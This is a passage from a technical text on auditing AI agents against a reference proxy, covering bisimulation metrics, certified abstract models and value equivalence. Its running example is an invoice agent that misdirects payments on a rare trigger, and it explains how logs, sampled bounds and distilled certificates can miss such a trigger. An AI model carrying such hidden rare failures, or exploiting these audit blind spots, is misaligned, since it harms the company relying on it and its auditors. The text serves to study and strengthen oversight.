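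The average distance over incoming invoices is 0.01, which equals the discounted loss calculated from the occupancy measures. The maximum is 1.0099. If triggers occurred once in a trillion invoices, the average would fall to a ten-billionth, but the maximum would still be about 1. The average is suited to deciding on a release, and the maximum to finding the cause of a failure, because it identifies the state where the proxy and the agent behave differently.

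The metric also reflects what happens after a trigger. Suppose that, after its first trigger, the agent sends every later payment to the wrong account too. The distance starting from a trigger rises to 100, and the distance starting from an ordinary invoice rises from 0.0099 to about 0.98. Until the first trigger, this agent's log would be identical to the original agent's.

Neither figure helps an auditor whose model of the agent lacks the trigger state. A month's log will probably contain no trigger, and a chain estimated from a log without one would be at distance 0 from the proxy in every state.

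### One distance for many properties

Researchers in formal verification usually work with labels instead of rewards and leave out the discount. In their version, the distance between two states is 1 if their labels differ. Otherwise it is the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions. This distance is the probability that runs from the two states ever have different labels at the same step, under the coupling that makes this least likely.

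They like this distance because it covers a whole language of properties at once. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, state the result as

δ(s, t) = sup_φ |φ(s) − φ(t)|,

where φ ranges over all formulas of the quantitative μ-calculus, a logic for describing how a system behaves over time. Each formula assigns a state a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of ever paying a wrong account. The logic can also express safety properties and more complicated patterns, such as the probability that every held invoice is eventually paid or rejected.

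Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, give an example with two states at distance 0.05 and an acceptable error of 0.1. A model checker needs to evaluate a formula for only one of the states, because the value for the other can differ by at most 0.05. If a proxy and an agent were also 0.05 apart, an auditor could verify a property of the proxy and apply the result to the agent with a margin of 0.05, even if nobody had thought of that property when computing the distance.

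Similar results hold for other logics. *(Metric) Bisimulation Games and Real-Valued Modal Logics for Coalgebras* (2017) proves that logical and behavioural distances coincide in a general setting that covers many kinds of transition system. *When Equivalence and Bisimulation Join Forces in Probabilistic Automata* (2013) proves that they coincide for a discounted logic.

In the invoice example, however, the undiscounted distance is 1, the largest possible value. Give the agent's trigger state the label "wrong account" and every other state the label "right account". Sooner or later the agent will meet a trigger, so the formula "eventually pays a wrong account" has the value 1 for the agent and 0 for the proxy. This is correct, but like the infinite divergence it does not depend on how rare triggers are. With discounting, the distance between ordinary states becomes

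x = 0.99(0.9999x + 0.0001),

or about 0.0098. That is the chance of a wrong payment in a run that has a 1% chance of stopping after each invoice.

### How far a small error can move the distance

The undiscounted distance can jump when a probability changes by a tiny amount. Fatmi and colleagues illustrated this in 2025 with pairs of coins:

- One person tosses a fair coin until it lands on tails, and another does the same with a coin whose chance of tails is higher by ε. The distance is ε/(0.5 + ε), so a small bias produces a small distance.
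- One coin always shows heads, while the other has a chance ε of showing tails. The distance is 0 if ε is 0 and 1 for any larger ε. This is the invoice example in another form.
- Two people toss coins forever, one fair and one slightly biased. The distance again jumps from 0 to 1, because over an endless run the excess of tails over heads keeps changing sign for the fair coin and grows without limit for the biased one.

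Fatmi and colleagues proved that the distance between bisimilar states stays small under small changes in the probabilities if some coupling is certain to bring the two runs to the very same state. Their 2026 paper shows that this condition is also necessary and extends it to other pairs of states. A distance δ is continuous exactly when some coupling brings the runs together with probability 1 − δ. An algorithm can check this in polynomial time, and the researchers added one to PRISM, a widely used model checker, where the check takes little time compared with computing the distance itself. In their example, two pairs of states each have distance 0.05. After a small change in the probabilities, one pair's distance rises slightly and the other's jumps to 1.

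When an auditor places an agent and a proxy side by side, they share no states, so their runs can never meet. By the theorem, the undiscounted distance between them is then continuous only if it is 1. Any smaller distance could jump after an arbitrarily small correction to the estimated probabilities. If runs really end, the auditor can avoid this by giving the agent and proxy the same final state. Discounting also avoids it, because differences in the distant future then count for almost nothing.

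Discounting makes early losses count for more than late ones, even when nobody wants them to. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) therefore develops versions for undiscounted rewards. At γ = 1, the fixed-point equation may have many solutions, so the paper defines the distance as the value of the attacker–defender game with payoffs added. In each round, a challenger picks one of two states and an action there. A matcher answers with an action in the other state and a coupling of the next states, and the challenger receives the difference in reward.

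The value of this game can be infinite, but it is finite if, whatever the challenger does, the matcher can bring the two runs to the same state soon enough and keep them together from then on. In the invoice example, the expected difference is 0.0001 on every invoice forever, so the undiscounted distance is infinite. Zurek and colleagues also have a bound for problems where the goal is a good long-run average. It assumes that the best achievable average is the same from every starting state. That is false here because the agent loses an average of 0.0001 per invoice and the proxy loses nothing.

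A second family of metrics in the paper is directed, meaning that the challenger must always act in the first state. A directed distance limits how far the first state's value can exceed the second's, but not the reverse, which resembles the one-sided bound needed for a release decision. When both policies are fixed, however, neither player has an action to choose, so the directed distance equals the ordinary one. An auditor can get a one-sided bound more simply by replacing |r(s) − r(t)| with the amount by which the agent's reward falls short of the proxy's, or with zero if it does not fall short. The proof of the value bound still works with this change.

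### Too strict about actions

Castro objects that the original metric matches actions by name, so it can assign a large distance to two states that offer the same opportunities under different action names. In his example, action a is best in state s and action b is best in state t. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of size K, both states have an optimal value of 10K, yet the distance between them is also 10K.

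Taylor, Precup and Panangaden had already proposed a remedy, lax bisimulation, which compares each action in one state with the most similar action in the other. In Castro's example this reduces the distance to 0. But lax bisimulation still depends on every action, including those that no sensible policy would take. Castro calls this pessimism and notes that it can be desirable when the aim is to guarantee safe behaviour.

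His own proposal, on-policy bisimulation, uses only the rewards and next states that a given policy produces. The calculations above use this version, and it is the natural choice for auditing a fixed agent. The original metric bounds differences in optimal value, but an agent under audit may be far from optimal, so the metric may be too small to bound differences in value under that agent's policy. In *MICo* (2021), Castro, Kastner and colleagues describe two states whose values under a particular policy differ by k times their bisimulation distance, where k can exceed 1.

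On-policy bisimulation can miss differences in agents' actions because it averages rewards over the policy's random choices. If the reward is the money saved or lost on an invoice, an agent that overpays by €100 half the time and underpays by €100 otherwise has the same average reward as one that always pays the right amount. If the next invoices are also the same, the distance is 0. The auditor can prevent this by including the chosen action in the state. The metric also applies to only one policy at a time, so the auditor must recalculate it when the agent changes.

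### The cost of computing it

The computation needs the transition probabilities and must compare every pair of states in every round. Castro and colleagues estimate that in practice the work for the original metric grows with the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states would multiply the work by about 32.

Pérez shows that the metric equals the value of a robust Markov decision process, in which one side chooses actions and an opponent chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set, here the set of couplings. The metric can therefore be computed with policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a complete policy. The experiments compared policy iteration with the standard fixed-point method on Frozen Lake, a toy problem in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes.

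| Grid | States | Pairs of states | Fixed-point method | Policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 625 | 333 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 5,298 seconds | 392 seconds |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 160,000 | Over two hours | Out of memory |

A speed-up of 13 to 22 times is substantial, but both methods failed at 400 states on a computer with 32 GB of memory. An agent whose state includes its whole message history has far more states than that, so an auditor can compute the exact metric only for a small abstract model of the agent.

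Castro's sampling method, which applies only to environments without randomness, avoids going through all pairs in every round. It starts with a distance of 0 everywhere, draws pairs of transitions, and raises an estimate whenever a sample implies a larger value. The estimates converge to the true metric if every pair keeps appearing. Until then, any errors are underestimates, which are the dangerous kind for a release decision. Castro also trained neural networks to approximate the metric in large or continuous environments, but the convergence proof does not cover these networks.

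MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings", simplifies the calculation itself. Castro and colleagues replace the cheapest coupling with the independent one, in which the two next states have nothing to do with each other:

U(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ E[U(S′, T′)], with S′ and T′ independent.

Computing the MICo distance requires no optimization, and the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of states. An algorithm can also learn the distance from sampled transitions in a stochastic environment. In experiments, learning MICo distances alongside the main task improved several agents that play Atari games.

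The on-policy bisimulation distance uses the coupling with the smallest expected distance, while MICo uses the independent coupling. An exact MICo distance is therefore at least as large, so it also bounds the difference in value. However, a state can be at a positive MICo distance from itself. If the invoice agent and an exact copy both start from an ordinary invoice, independent coupling allows one to meet a trigger when the other doesn't, and the MICo distance between them is about 0.0198. The distance between the agent and the proxy is 0.0099, so the agent is twice as far from itself as from the proxy. An auditor can therefore use MICo to bound a difference in losses, but not to determine whether two systems are the same.

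Zurek and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the MICo distance becomes infinite for every pair of states, including a state and itself, in a chain that keeps mixing among states with different rewards. They suggest letting the two runs move independently until they meet and then keeping them together, which makes the distance from a state to itself zero.

### The choice of rewards and labels

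Every distance in this family depends on what the auditor records. If the invoice agent's reward depends only on whether it paid an invoice, and not on whom it paid, the agent and proxy are bisimilar. If the penalty for a wrong payment is 500 instead of 1, all the distances become 500 times larger. Labels can also be too detailed. If they include the wording of the payment reference, two agents that always pay the right account may be at the maximum distance because one writes "Invoice 112" and the other "Inv. 112".

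Total variation avoids this choice by counting every difference, including harmless ones. With a bisimulation metric, the auditor has to say which differences matter, and others can dispute the choice. The auditor can also compute the distance separately for several rewards, such as money lost and days of delay. If the metric uses labels, merging two of them never increases the distance, so a distance that is small under a detailed set of labels stays small under every coarser set made from it.

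## Simplified models that come with a proved error bound

Delgrange and colleagues showed in 2022 how an auditor can bound the average bisimulation distance from recorded runs, without computing the metric itself or knowing the environment's transition probabilities. But at the usual discount factors, the errors measured in their experiments and later ones make the bound too loose to rule anything out.

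### Two errors that a run reveals

The method needs an encoder φ, which assigns each real state s to an abstract state φ(s), and a second function that turns abstract actions into real ones. The distilled policy can then act both in the abstract model and in the real environment. While it runs in the real environment, the auditor compares each reward and each next state with the abstract model's predictions. The average errors are the local losses:

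L_R = E |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = E TV(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)).

R̄ and P̄ are the abstract model's rewards and transition probabilities, and φP(· | s, a) is the distribution of the real next state after encoding. The averages cover the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. In 2019 Gelada and colleagues bounded the bisimulation distance with global losses, which cover the whole state space and are often impossible to measure.

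The proof is short for the discounted distance based on labels, which lies between 0 and 1. Let D be the average distance between a visited state and its abstract state. The encoder keeps labels, so s and φ(s) can differ only in what follows. The real next state s′ is on average D away from its own encoding φ(s′), because in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the present one. The encoded next state differs from the abstract model's prediction by at most L_P on average, since no two states are more than 1 apart. Therefore

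D ≤ γ(D + L_P), and so D ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ).

The bound on the distance based on rewards is L_R + γL_P/(1 − γ), with rewards weighted by 1 − γ. The average error in the discounted probability of an event, such as reaching a failure state, is at most γL_P/(1 − γ).

### How many steps the estimate takes

The reward loss is easy to estimate from a run. The transition loss is harder, because a real state in a continuous environment hardly ever occurs twice, so the auditor sees one next state and not a distribution. Delgrange and colleagues therefore average

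1 − P̄(φ(sₜ₊₁) | φ(sₜ), aₜ),

which is the probability that the abstract model gave to anything other than what happened. This overstates the loss in a random environment. Take an abstract model of the invoice queue with two states, ordinary and trigger, and exactly the right probabilities. Its true transition loss is 0, but the estimate settles at about 0.0002, and the bound at γ = 0.99 is 0.0198. The MICo distance from the invoice agent to itself has the same value, because both calculations compare two independent draws of the next invoice.

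Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, gives the number of steps. To estimate both losses within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the auditor needs

ln(80) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 21,900 steps,

or 219 days of invoices. However, the bound multiplies any error in L_P by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99. An abstract model that predicted every one of those 21,900 steps perfectly would still get a bound of 0.99 on a distance that cannot exceed 1.

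For a margin of 0.01 on the probability of an event, the auditor has to estimate L_P to within 0.01(1 − γ)/γ. The number of steps this takes grows with the square of γ/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Steps for an event's probability | Time at 100 invoices a day | Steps for the expected return, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 million | 49 years | 66 million |
| 0.99 | 215 million | 5,900 years | 560 billion |
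| 0.999 | 22 billion | 600,000 years | 5.5 quadrillion |

The figures in the last column also use a margin of 0.01. They grow roughly with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), because a wrongly predicted state can affect every later reward. The same margin is stricter at higher γ, since the range of possible returns widens from 10 to 1,000. Producing 215 million steps is feasible for a simulator of a pole on a cart but not for an agent that needs minutes for each task.

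Even these numbers are optimistic. The proof treats the steps of a single long run as independent draws from the long-run distribution, but consecutive steps are usually similar.

### The losses that experiments found

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on five simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a two-jointed arm, holding a pendulum upright and landing a spacecraft. The reward loss was low, but the transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most cases. They describe these values as upper bounds on the average bisimulation distance, but their formula multiplies the transition loss by γ/(1 − γ). With a loss of 0.2, the bound exceeds 1 when γ is above 5/6.

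Losses of this size are hard to avoid when a model divides a continuous space into cells. Suppose the real system always spends five steps in a cell and then leaves. The abstract model doesn't track how long the system has been there, so its best prediction is an 80% chance of staying and a 20% chance of leaving. Its transition loss is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. This error may matter little in practice if the next cell is much like the current one, but the bound treats any two abstract states as completely different. The 2022 paper has a tighter version for rewards that accounts for how much rewards and transitions vary between abstract states.

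Training was also difficult because the encoder tended to collapse, mapping nearly every real state to one or two abstract ones. The researchers countered this by adding penalty terms and replaying transitions from rarely used abstract states more often.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023), the successor to the first method, minimizes the reward and transition losses directly, along with a Wasserstein distance between the original policy's long-run behaviour and that of the distilled policy in the abstract model. The first method maximized a lower bound on the likelihood of the recorded runs, so it reduced these local losses only indirectly. With the new method, collapse did not occur and training was up to ten times faster.

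The 2023 method also corrects how the abstract model predicts the next state. Each abstract state is a string of bits, and the older model predicted every bit independently. In one example, a state leads to a goal half the time and to each of two unsafe states a quarter of the time. The best fit with independent bits gives a 25% chance of reaching a state that is both a goal and unsafe, though no such state exists. The new model avoids this by predicting each bit given the ones before it.

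The researchers repeated the five tasks with γ = 0.99. The last two columns below come from their losses, the formula, and a model check of the abstract model.

| Task | Abstract states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Bound on the label distance | Discounted probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| Car on a hill | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
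| Two-jointed arm | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| Spacecraft | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Since the distance is never more than 1, none of these bounds rules out any possible value. The losses therefore can't serve as certificates, but they are still useful for choosing between two abstract models. More reassuringly, Delgrange and colleagues also ran each distilled policy in the real task and compared its average return with the value computed in the abstract model. The differences ranged from 0.04 for the spacecraft to 4.3 for the pendulum. If rewards are on the scale that the theory requires, possible returns at this discount factor span 100 units, so the predictions were fairly accurate. However, this check covers only the average return from one starting point.

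The failure figures come from time-to-failure checks, which test whether a run goes wrong before the episode ends. For the pole, failure means an unsafe position or angle, and for the car and the arm it means never reaching the goal. The figures are discounted, so later failures count for less and the figures can't be read as failure rates. A failure after 200 steps counts for 0.13 of an immediate one. For the pendulum, failure means ending the episode outside the safe region, so it is always counted at the final step. If episodes last 200 steps, a discounted value of 0.035 would correspond to failure in about a quarter of them.

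### Which policy the guarantee covers

A neural network trained on the pendulum chooses its action from the exact angle and speed. The abstract model supplies only an abstract state, so the network can't run inside that model, and a model checker can't examine the network there. The researchers therefore distil a second policy that needs only abstract states, and their guarantee covers only that policy.

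The evaluation uses only the original network's score. In both studies, the distilled policies matched the original policies' returns, and in the 2023 study they sometimes exceeded them. Each return is an average over 30 episodes, which is too few to reveal a rare failure. The 2023 paper suggests that distillation can remove some of the original's fragility, because the distilled policy acts similarly in states that behave alike, but an auditor of the original wants to find that fragility. Policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, took a lot of work to distil, and the researchers take a failed distillation as a sign that the original lacks robustness.

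The invoice agent is an extreme case. Suppose the encoder puts all invoices into a single abstract state and the distilled policy always pays the right account. The abstract model then predicts every reward and next state correctly, so both losses are 0 and the certificate is as good as sampling allows. The certificate is true, but it describes the distilled policy, which never pays the wrong account, and not the agent, which misdirects one payment in 10,000.

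To extend the certificate to the agent, the auditor has to add a bound on how much the agent and the distilled policy differ when both run in the real environment. The bound uTε, calculated from their disagreement rate, is sufficient. The total error is the sum of the two errors, so it is at least as large as the error from comparing actions, and a rare disagreement is as hard to find as before.

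The other option is to deploy the distilled policy in the agent's place, so that the certificate applies to the system in use. That system still contains a neural network, the encoder, but the auditor measures the local losses with the encoder running, so they already include its mistakes. The drawback is losing whatever the simpler policy cannot do. In the invoice example nothing is lost, and the change would save 0.01 units a day. A real distilled policy, fitted to past payments, might not be able to handle invoices from a new supplier and would have to pass them to a person.

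In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) leave out the original network. Their procedure alternates between improving a policy on abstract states and improving the abstraction, so the guarantee applies directly to the trained policy. They used it for an agent that crosses a large grid while avoiding moving obstacles. They divided the grid into rooms, trained small policies for leaving each room, and had a planner choose among these policies based on their estimated chances of success. The combined controller reached the target with high probability, and its observed success rate was close to the abstract models' predictions. A standard learning algorithm trained on the whole grid never found a policy that reached the target.

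A certified policy may also need updates, and an abstraction that suits the old policy may be wrong for the new one. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, illustrate this with a common state and a rare one that share an abstract state. The rare state occurs with probability ε. One action gives a reward of 2 in the common state and −2/ε in the rare one, which is −20,000 when ε is 0.0001. The old policy almost never takes this action, so the two states have nearly the same value and merging them looks harmless. A new policy that always takes it gets a negative reward on average, although the action is the best one in the common state.

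Their remedy is to limit each update so that no action's probability falls below 2 − C times or rises above C times its previous value, where C lies between 1 and 2. With C = 1.1, each probability can change by at most 10%. On 57 Atari games, an algorithm based on this idea matched or beat both the standard PPO method and an earlier method that also learns an abstract model. If the policy changes by more than the limit, an auditor should assume that the certificate no longer holds and measure the losses again.

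### From the average to one rare state

The bound on D is an average over visited states. A single state can be much further from its abstract counterpart, but not without limit. If state s makes up a share ξ(s) of all visits, its distance contributes ξ(s) · d(s, φ(s)) to the average, so

d(s, φ(s)) ≤ D / ξ(s).

For a trigger invoice, ξ(s) is 0.0001 and the factor is 10,000. When two real states share an abstract state, their factors add, so the distance between an ordinary invoice and a trigger is at most about 10,001 times the average.

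To show that a trigger is within 0.1 of its abstract state, the auditor would need an average distance of at most 0.00001. At γ = 0.99, this requires a transition loss of about one in ten million. Estimating the loss that precisely would take about 215 trillion steps, or 5.9 billion years at 100 invoices a day.

Conversely, a serious mistake about a rare state barely changes the losses. Suppose the distilled policy does copy the agent's error, but the abstract model gives the trigger a reward of 0 instead of −1. This adds only 0.0001 to the reward loss. *Deep SPI* describes a worse case where the abstract model assigns a reward of 20 to a state in a region where every real reward is negative. The policy that collected the data hardly ever went there, so the mistake had almost no effect on the losses.

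The same factor applies to the start of a run. If every episode begins in the same state and lasts 200 steps, the starting state makes up about one visit in 200, and its bound is 200 times the average. The published failure probabilities are all for runs that begin in that state.

### Assumptions that a language-model agent may break

The theorem requires ergodicity, meaning the policy's long-run behaviour must not depend on where it started. Tasks that reset after each episode satisfy this, and so does the invoice queue in the worked example. A language-model agent whose history keeps growing violates the assumption because it never returns to an earlier state. Clearing the history after each invoice restores the assumption only if nothing else, such as a memory file or an edited supplier record, carries over.

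Irreversible events are a bigger problem. If the agent can permanently lock the company out of its bank account, the long-run average would describe only the time after the lockout. According to the 2022 paper, without ergodicity the guarantees hold only within a region that the system never leaves. They would therefore not cover the lockout itself, which is the step an auditor most wants to know about.

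The theory requires bounded rewards, rescaled so that the best and worst differ by 1. This is easy to arrange, but it changes how much money a given tolerance represents. If one wrong payment can cost €100,000, a reward loss of 0.01 corresponds to an average loss of €1,000 per invoice.

The environment must also stay the same between the audit and the agent's use. This is doubtful for an invoice agent, because suppliers change their bank details and fraudsters change their methods. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is about agents in environments that change.

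The assumption about labels is easy to meet in the control tasks but is probably the hardest one for a language-model agent to meet. The encoder has to preserve the label of every state. The researchers guarantee this by copying the label into the first bits of the abstract state, which works because a short formula gives the label. For example, a pole is at an unsafe angle when the angle is at least 0.15 radians. But no formula applied to the text of an invoice can determine whether the account on it belongs to the supplier. If the auditor had a program that reliably labelled wrong payments, the company could use it to block them.

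## Value equivalence

The abstract models that Delgrange and colleagues trained often mispredicted the next state but predicted average returns fairly well. If an auditor needs only the return, such a model may be good enough. Value equivalence makes this idea precise by requiring two models to agree only on the quantities they will be used to compute.

### Matching Bellman updates

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the principle for models of environments, which an agent can use to plan ahead. Take any function v that gives each state a number, such as a rough guess at its value. The Bellman update of v under a policy π is

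T_π v(s) = E[R(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where π supplies the action A and the environment supplies the next state S′. The update replaces the guess for s with the expected reward of one step plus the discounted guess for the state that follows. Repeating it brings any starting function closer and closer to the policy's true value function V^π.

A model of the environment has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and therefore its own update T̃_π. Model and environment are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

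T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

Suppose the environment moves from state s to x or y with equal probability, and v is 4 at x, 6 at y and 5 at z. A model with the right rewards that always moves from s to z never predicts the right next state, but its update for s is correct because the average of 4 and 6 is 5. If the model must also match the environment's updates for a function that is 1 at x and 0 elsewhere, it is no longer value equivalent, because that function's expected next value is 0.5 in the environment and 0 in the model.

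Adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of acceptable models. For a finite environment with known rewards, Grimm and colleagues bound the number of transition probabilities that remain free. If |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, then m policies and k functions, all linearly independent, leave at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk).

A transition model with ten states and two actions has 180 free numbers. Requiring it to match the true model for five functions and two policies, one for each action, leaves at most 100 of them free. With ten functions, none are free, so only the true model qualifies. With ten functions but only one policy, at most 100 remain free, because the policy may never take one of the actions.

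The principle is most useful when a model is too simple to describe the environment fully. In experiments on grid navigation, a catching game and pole balancing, Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to make the observed transitions as likely as possible. *VPFlow* (2026), a planning method for reaching goals with imperfect models, applies the same idea by treating two predicted states as equivalent if the value function assigns them the same value for the goal.

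### Proper value equivalence

One difficulty is choosing the functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed this choice by comparing the results of infinitely many updates instead of one. Since repeated updates lead to the policy's value function from any starting point, the condition becomes

Ṽ^π = V^π for every π in Π,

where Ṽ^π is the value function that the model gives to π.

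Many models can satisfy this condition even when Π contains every policy. A model can misrepresent anything that never affects reward, such as the background of an image. In a four-room grid world, one such model allowed diagonal moves that the real grid forbids, although every policy had the same value in both.

If every policy has the same value in the model and the environment, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Grimm and colleagues show that matching all deterministic policies is enough, because some optimal policy is always deterministic. But leaving out even one deterministic policy can break the guarantee. If the missing policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it, and a planner would then choose a worse policy.

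### MuZero and policies outside the set

MuZero is a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi using a learned model. It trains the model to predict rewards, values and MuZero's own actions, but not the next board or screen. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under a smoothness assumption, reducing a simplified version of MuZero's training loss also reduces the error in proper value equivalence. However, this holds only for the policy MuZero is currently following, while the result on optimal policies requires the model's values to match the environment's for all deterministic policies. They improved MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games by also training the model on the values of past policies.

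*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far the equivalence holds in practice. The researchers trained 30 agents each on pole balancing and a lunar landing task, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards accurately over a few steps, but the errors grew over more steps, even for the policy that had produced the training data. Errors were larger still for sequences of actions that this policy rarely chose. MuZero normally searches mainly among actions its policy favours. When the researchers removed that preference, planning with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and Breakout.

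An auditor who tests agents in a simulator faces the same problem, because a simulator that predicts one agent's returns well may still mispredict those of a successor that acts differently.

Training for correct values can also make a model ignore rare events. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) studied MuZero's loss and related losses with models that predict random outcomes. Training usually compares the value of one sampled prediction with the value of one observed state. On average, this adds the variance of the model's predictions to the error, so training favours models whose predictions vary too little.

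The invoice agent shows how serious this can be. Suppose a model of the agent at work predicts that the next invoice is a trigger with probability q, when the true probability is 0.0001. A trigger is worth 1 unit less than an ordinary invoice, so the average squared difference between a sampled prediction and an observed outcome is

q(1 − 0.0001) + 0.0001(1 − q) = 0.0001 + 0.9998q.

This is smallest at q = 0, so a model trained perfectly on unlimited data would predict that triggers never occur. Subtracting the variance of the model's predictions, as Voelcker and colleagues propose, moves the minimum to the correct value, q = 0.0001. Deterministic models, like the one in MuZero, do not have this problem when learning from such comparisons.

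### From environments to agents

Grimm and colleagues compare two environment models by trying out policies in them. An auditor compares two policies, the agent's and the proxy's, so the roles have to change. Here is one way to adapt the definition:

1. Choose a set ℰ of environments, such as the company's ordinary invoice queue and the queue at the end of the financial year.
2. Choose a set ℛ of reward functions, each of which gives a number to every pair of state and action. One might count invoices processed and another the money sent to wrong accounts.
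3. For each environment e and reward r, find the agent's expected return V^π(e, r) and the proxy's expected return V^π̂(e, r), from the same starting state.
4. Call agent and proxy value equivalent for ℰ and ℛ if the two returns are equal for every e and r.
5. For a certificate, replace equality with a tolerance: |V^π(e, r) − V^π̂(e, r)| ≤ ε for every e and r.

Parts of this adaptation already exist in research on imitation learning. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that an expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward, even if it never recovers the weights. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) covers a broader class of functions. If a learner's expected totals match the expert's for every function in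 a class that contains the true objective, the learner performs as well as the expert. Both papers consider one environment at a time, so the set ℰ is the main addition.

Weighted sums let an auditor cover infinitely many rewards with a short list. Suppose r = w₁f₁ + … + w_K f_K, and let μᵢ and μ̂ᵢ be the agent's and the proxy's expected discounted totals of feature fᵢ. Then

|V^π − V^π̂| ≤ |w₁| |μ₁ − μ̂₁| + … + |w_K| |μ_K − μ̂_K|.

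If the features are invoices processed, money misdirected and days of delay, the auditor needs only three comparisons per environment. Others can then weight delay against money as they like.

To make these comparisons, the auditor should run both the agent and the proxy in the environment. Swamy and colleagues show that if the totals from such runs match to within ε per step, the difference in performance over T steps grows at most in proportion to εT. If the auditor has only the agent's recorded runs and compares long-run values of actions on them, the difference can grow in proportion to εT². The bounds for action agreement differ in the same way.

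### Equal returns from different actions

Suppose the company has two bank accounts with enough money in both. The agent always pays from one and the proxy always pays from the other. Both pay the right supplier, at the same cost and with the same effect on later invoices. With their policies fixed, the states of the agent and the proxy are bisimilar, so the bound from the bisimulation metric implies that their expected returns are equal. Yet their action-agreement rate is 0 because they never choose the same action.

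However, equal returns do not imply bisimilarity. Suppose one policy loses 0.99 units on the first invoice only, and another loses 1 unit on the second invoice only. With γ = 0.99, both have a return of −0.99, but their immediate rewards differ.

In the example with two bank accounts, adding a reward of 1 for each payment from the agent's account gives the agent a return of 100 and the proxy a return of 0. The agent and the proxy are then neither bisimilar nor value equivalent.

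In the main invoice example, the verdict depends just as much on the chosen rewards. The returns below start from an ordinary invoice.

| Reward function | Agent | Proxy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each invoice processed | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| −1 for each wrong payment | −0.0099 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Sum of the two | 99.9901 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| −€100,000 for each wrong payment | −€990 | €0 | €990 |

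The agent and the proxy are identical in invoices processed, and more data on that measure would not reveal a difference. They differ by 0.0099 in loss, and by the same amount in combined reward. An auditor who tolerates an error of 1% of the return would overlook this difference, because it is only about 0.01% of a return of 100. It is therefore safer to set a separate tolerance for each harm.

At the other extreme, the auditor could use a separate reward for every state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The expected return under each reward is the pair's occupancy divided by 1 − γ. If all these returns match, the occupancy measures match too, and the two policies have the same action probabilities in every state they visit. The criterion is then as strict as comparing the whole policies. The invoice example needs only four such rewards, but a language-model agent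 has far too many states for this approach.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, studied the corresponding question for environment models, which is how many goals are needed to determine the environment from an agent's values. In a maze with one goal, the best achievable value depends only on the distance to the goal, so two squares at the same distance have the same value and can't be told apart. Letcher and colleagues proved that in finite environments without randomness, one goal with a generic reward is enough, because such a reward almost never gives two states the same value. With randomness, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

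In their experiments, fewer goals were enough. On three versions of a grid world, they recovered the environment almost perfectly from one goal when there was no randomness, four with random wind and 20 with random teleporting. A short list of well-chosen rewards can therefore be a stricter test than it looks. But the experiments used the agents' values for every state and action, whereas an auditor often sees only average returns from a few starting points.

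### Effort and blind spots

Value equivalence is useful because the auditor spends effort only on what affects the decision. If the company wants to know whether the agent loses too much money, it doesn't matter which bank account the agent pays from. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, a small class of models can be sufficient for a restricted set of policies and functions even if it would simulate the whole environment poorly.

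*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) extends the argument to cases where exact equivalence is impossible. It describes an environment with many parts, where the nth part contributes at most 1/n reward per step. Learning every part takes a long time, although most of them hardly matter. The paper's algorithm instead treats learning as a compression problem, with guarantees for either the simplest model within a tolerated loss or the best model of a given size. An auditor could likewise fix a tolerance and then look for the simplest proxy that meets it.

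Lengthening the list of harms is also cheap in data. Suppose each harm costs between 0 and 1 unit per invoice and invoices are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the agent's average cost for K harms within ε, all with probability 1 − δ, takes

ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

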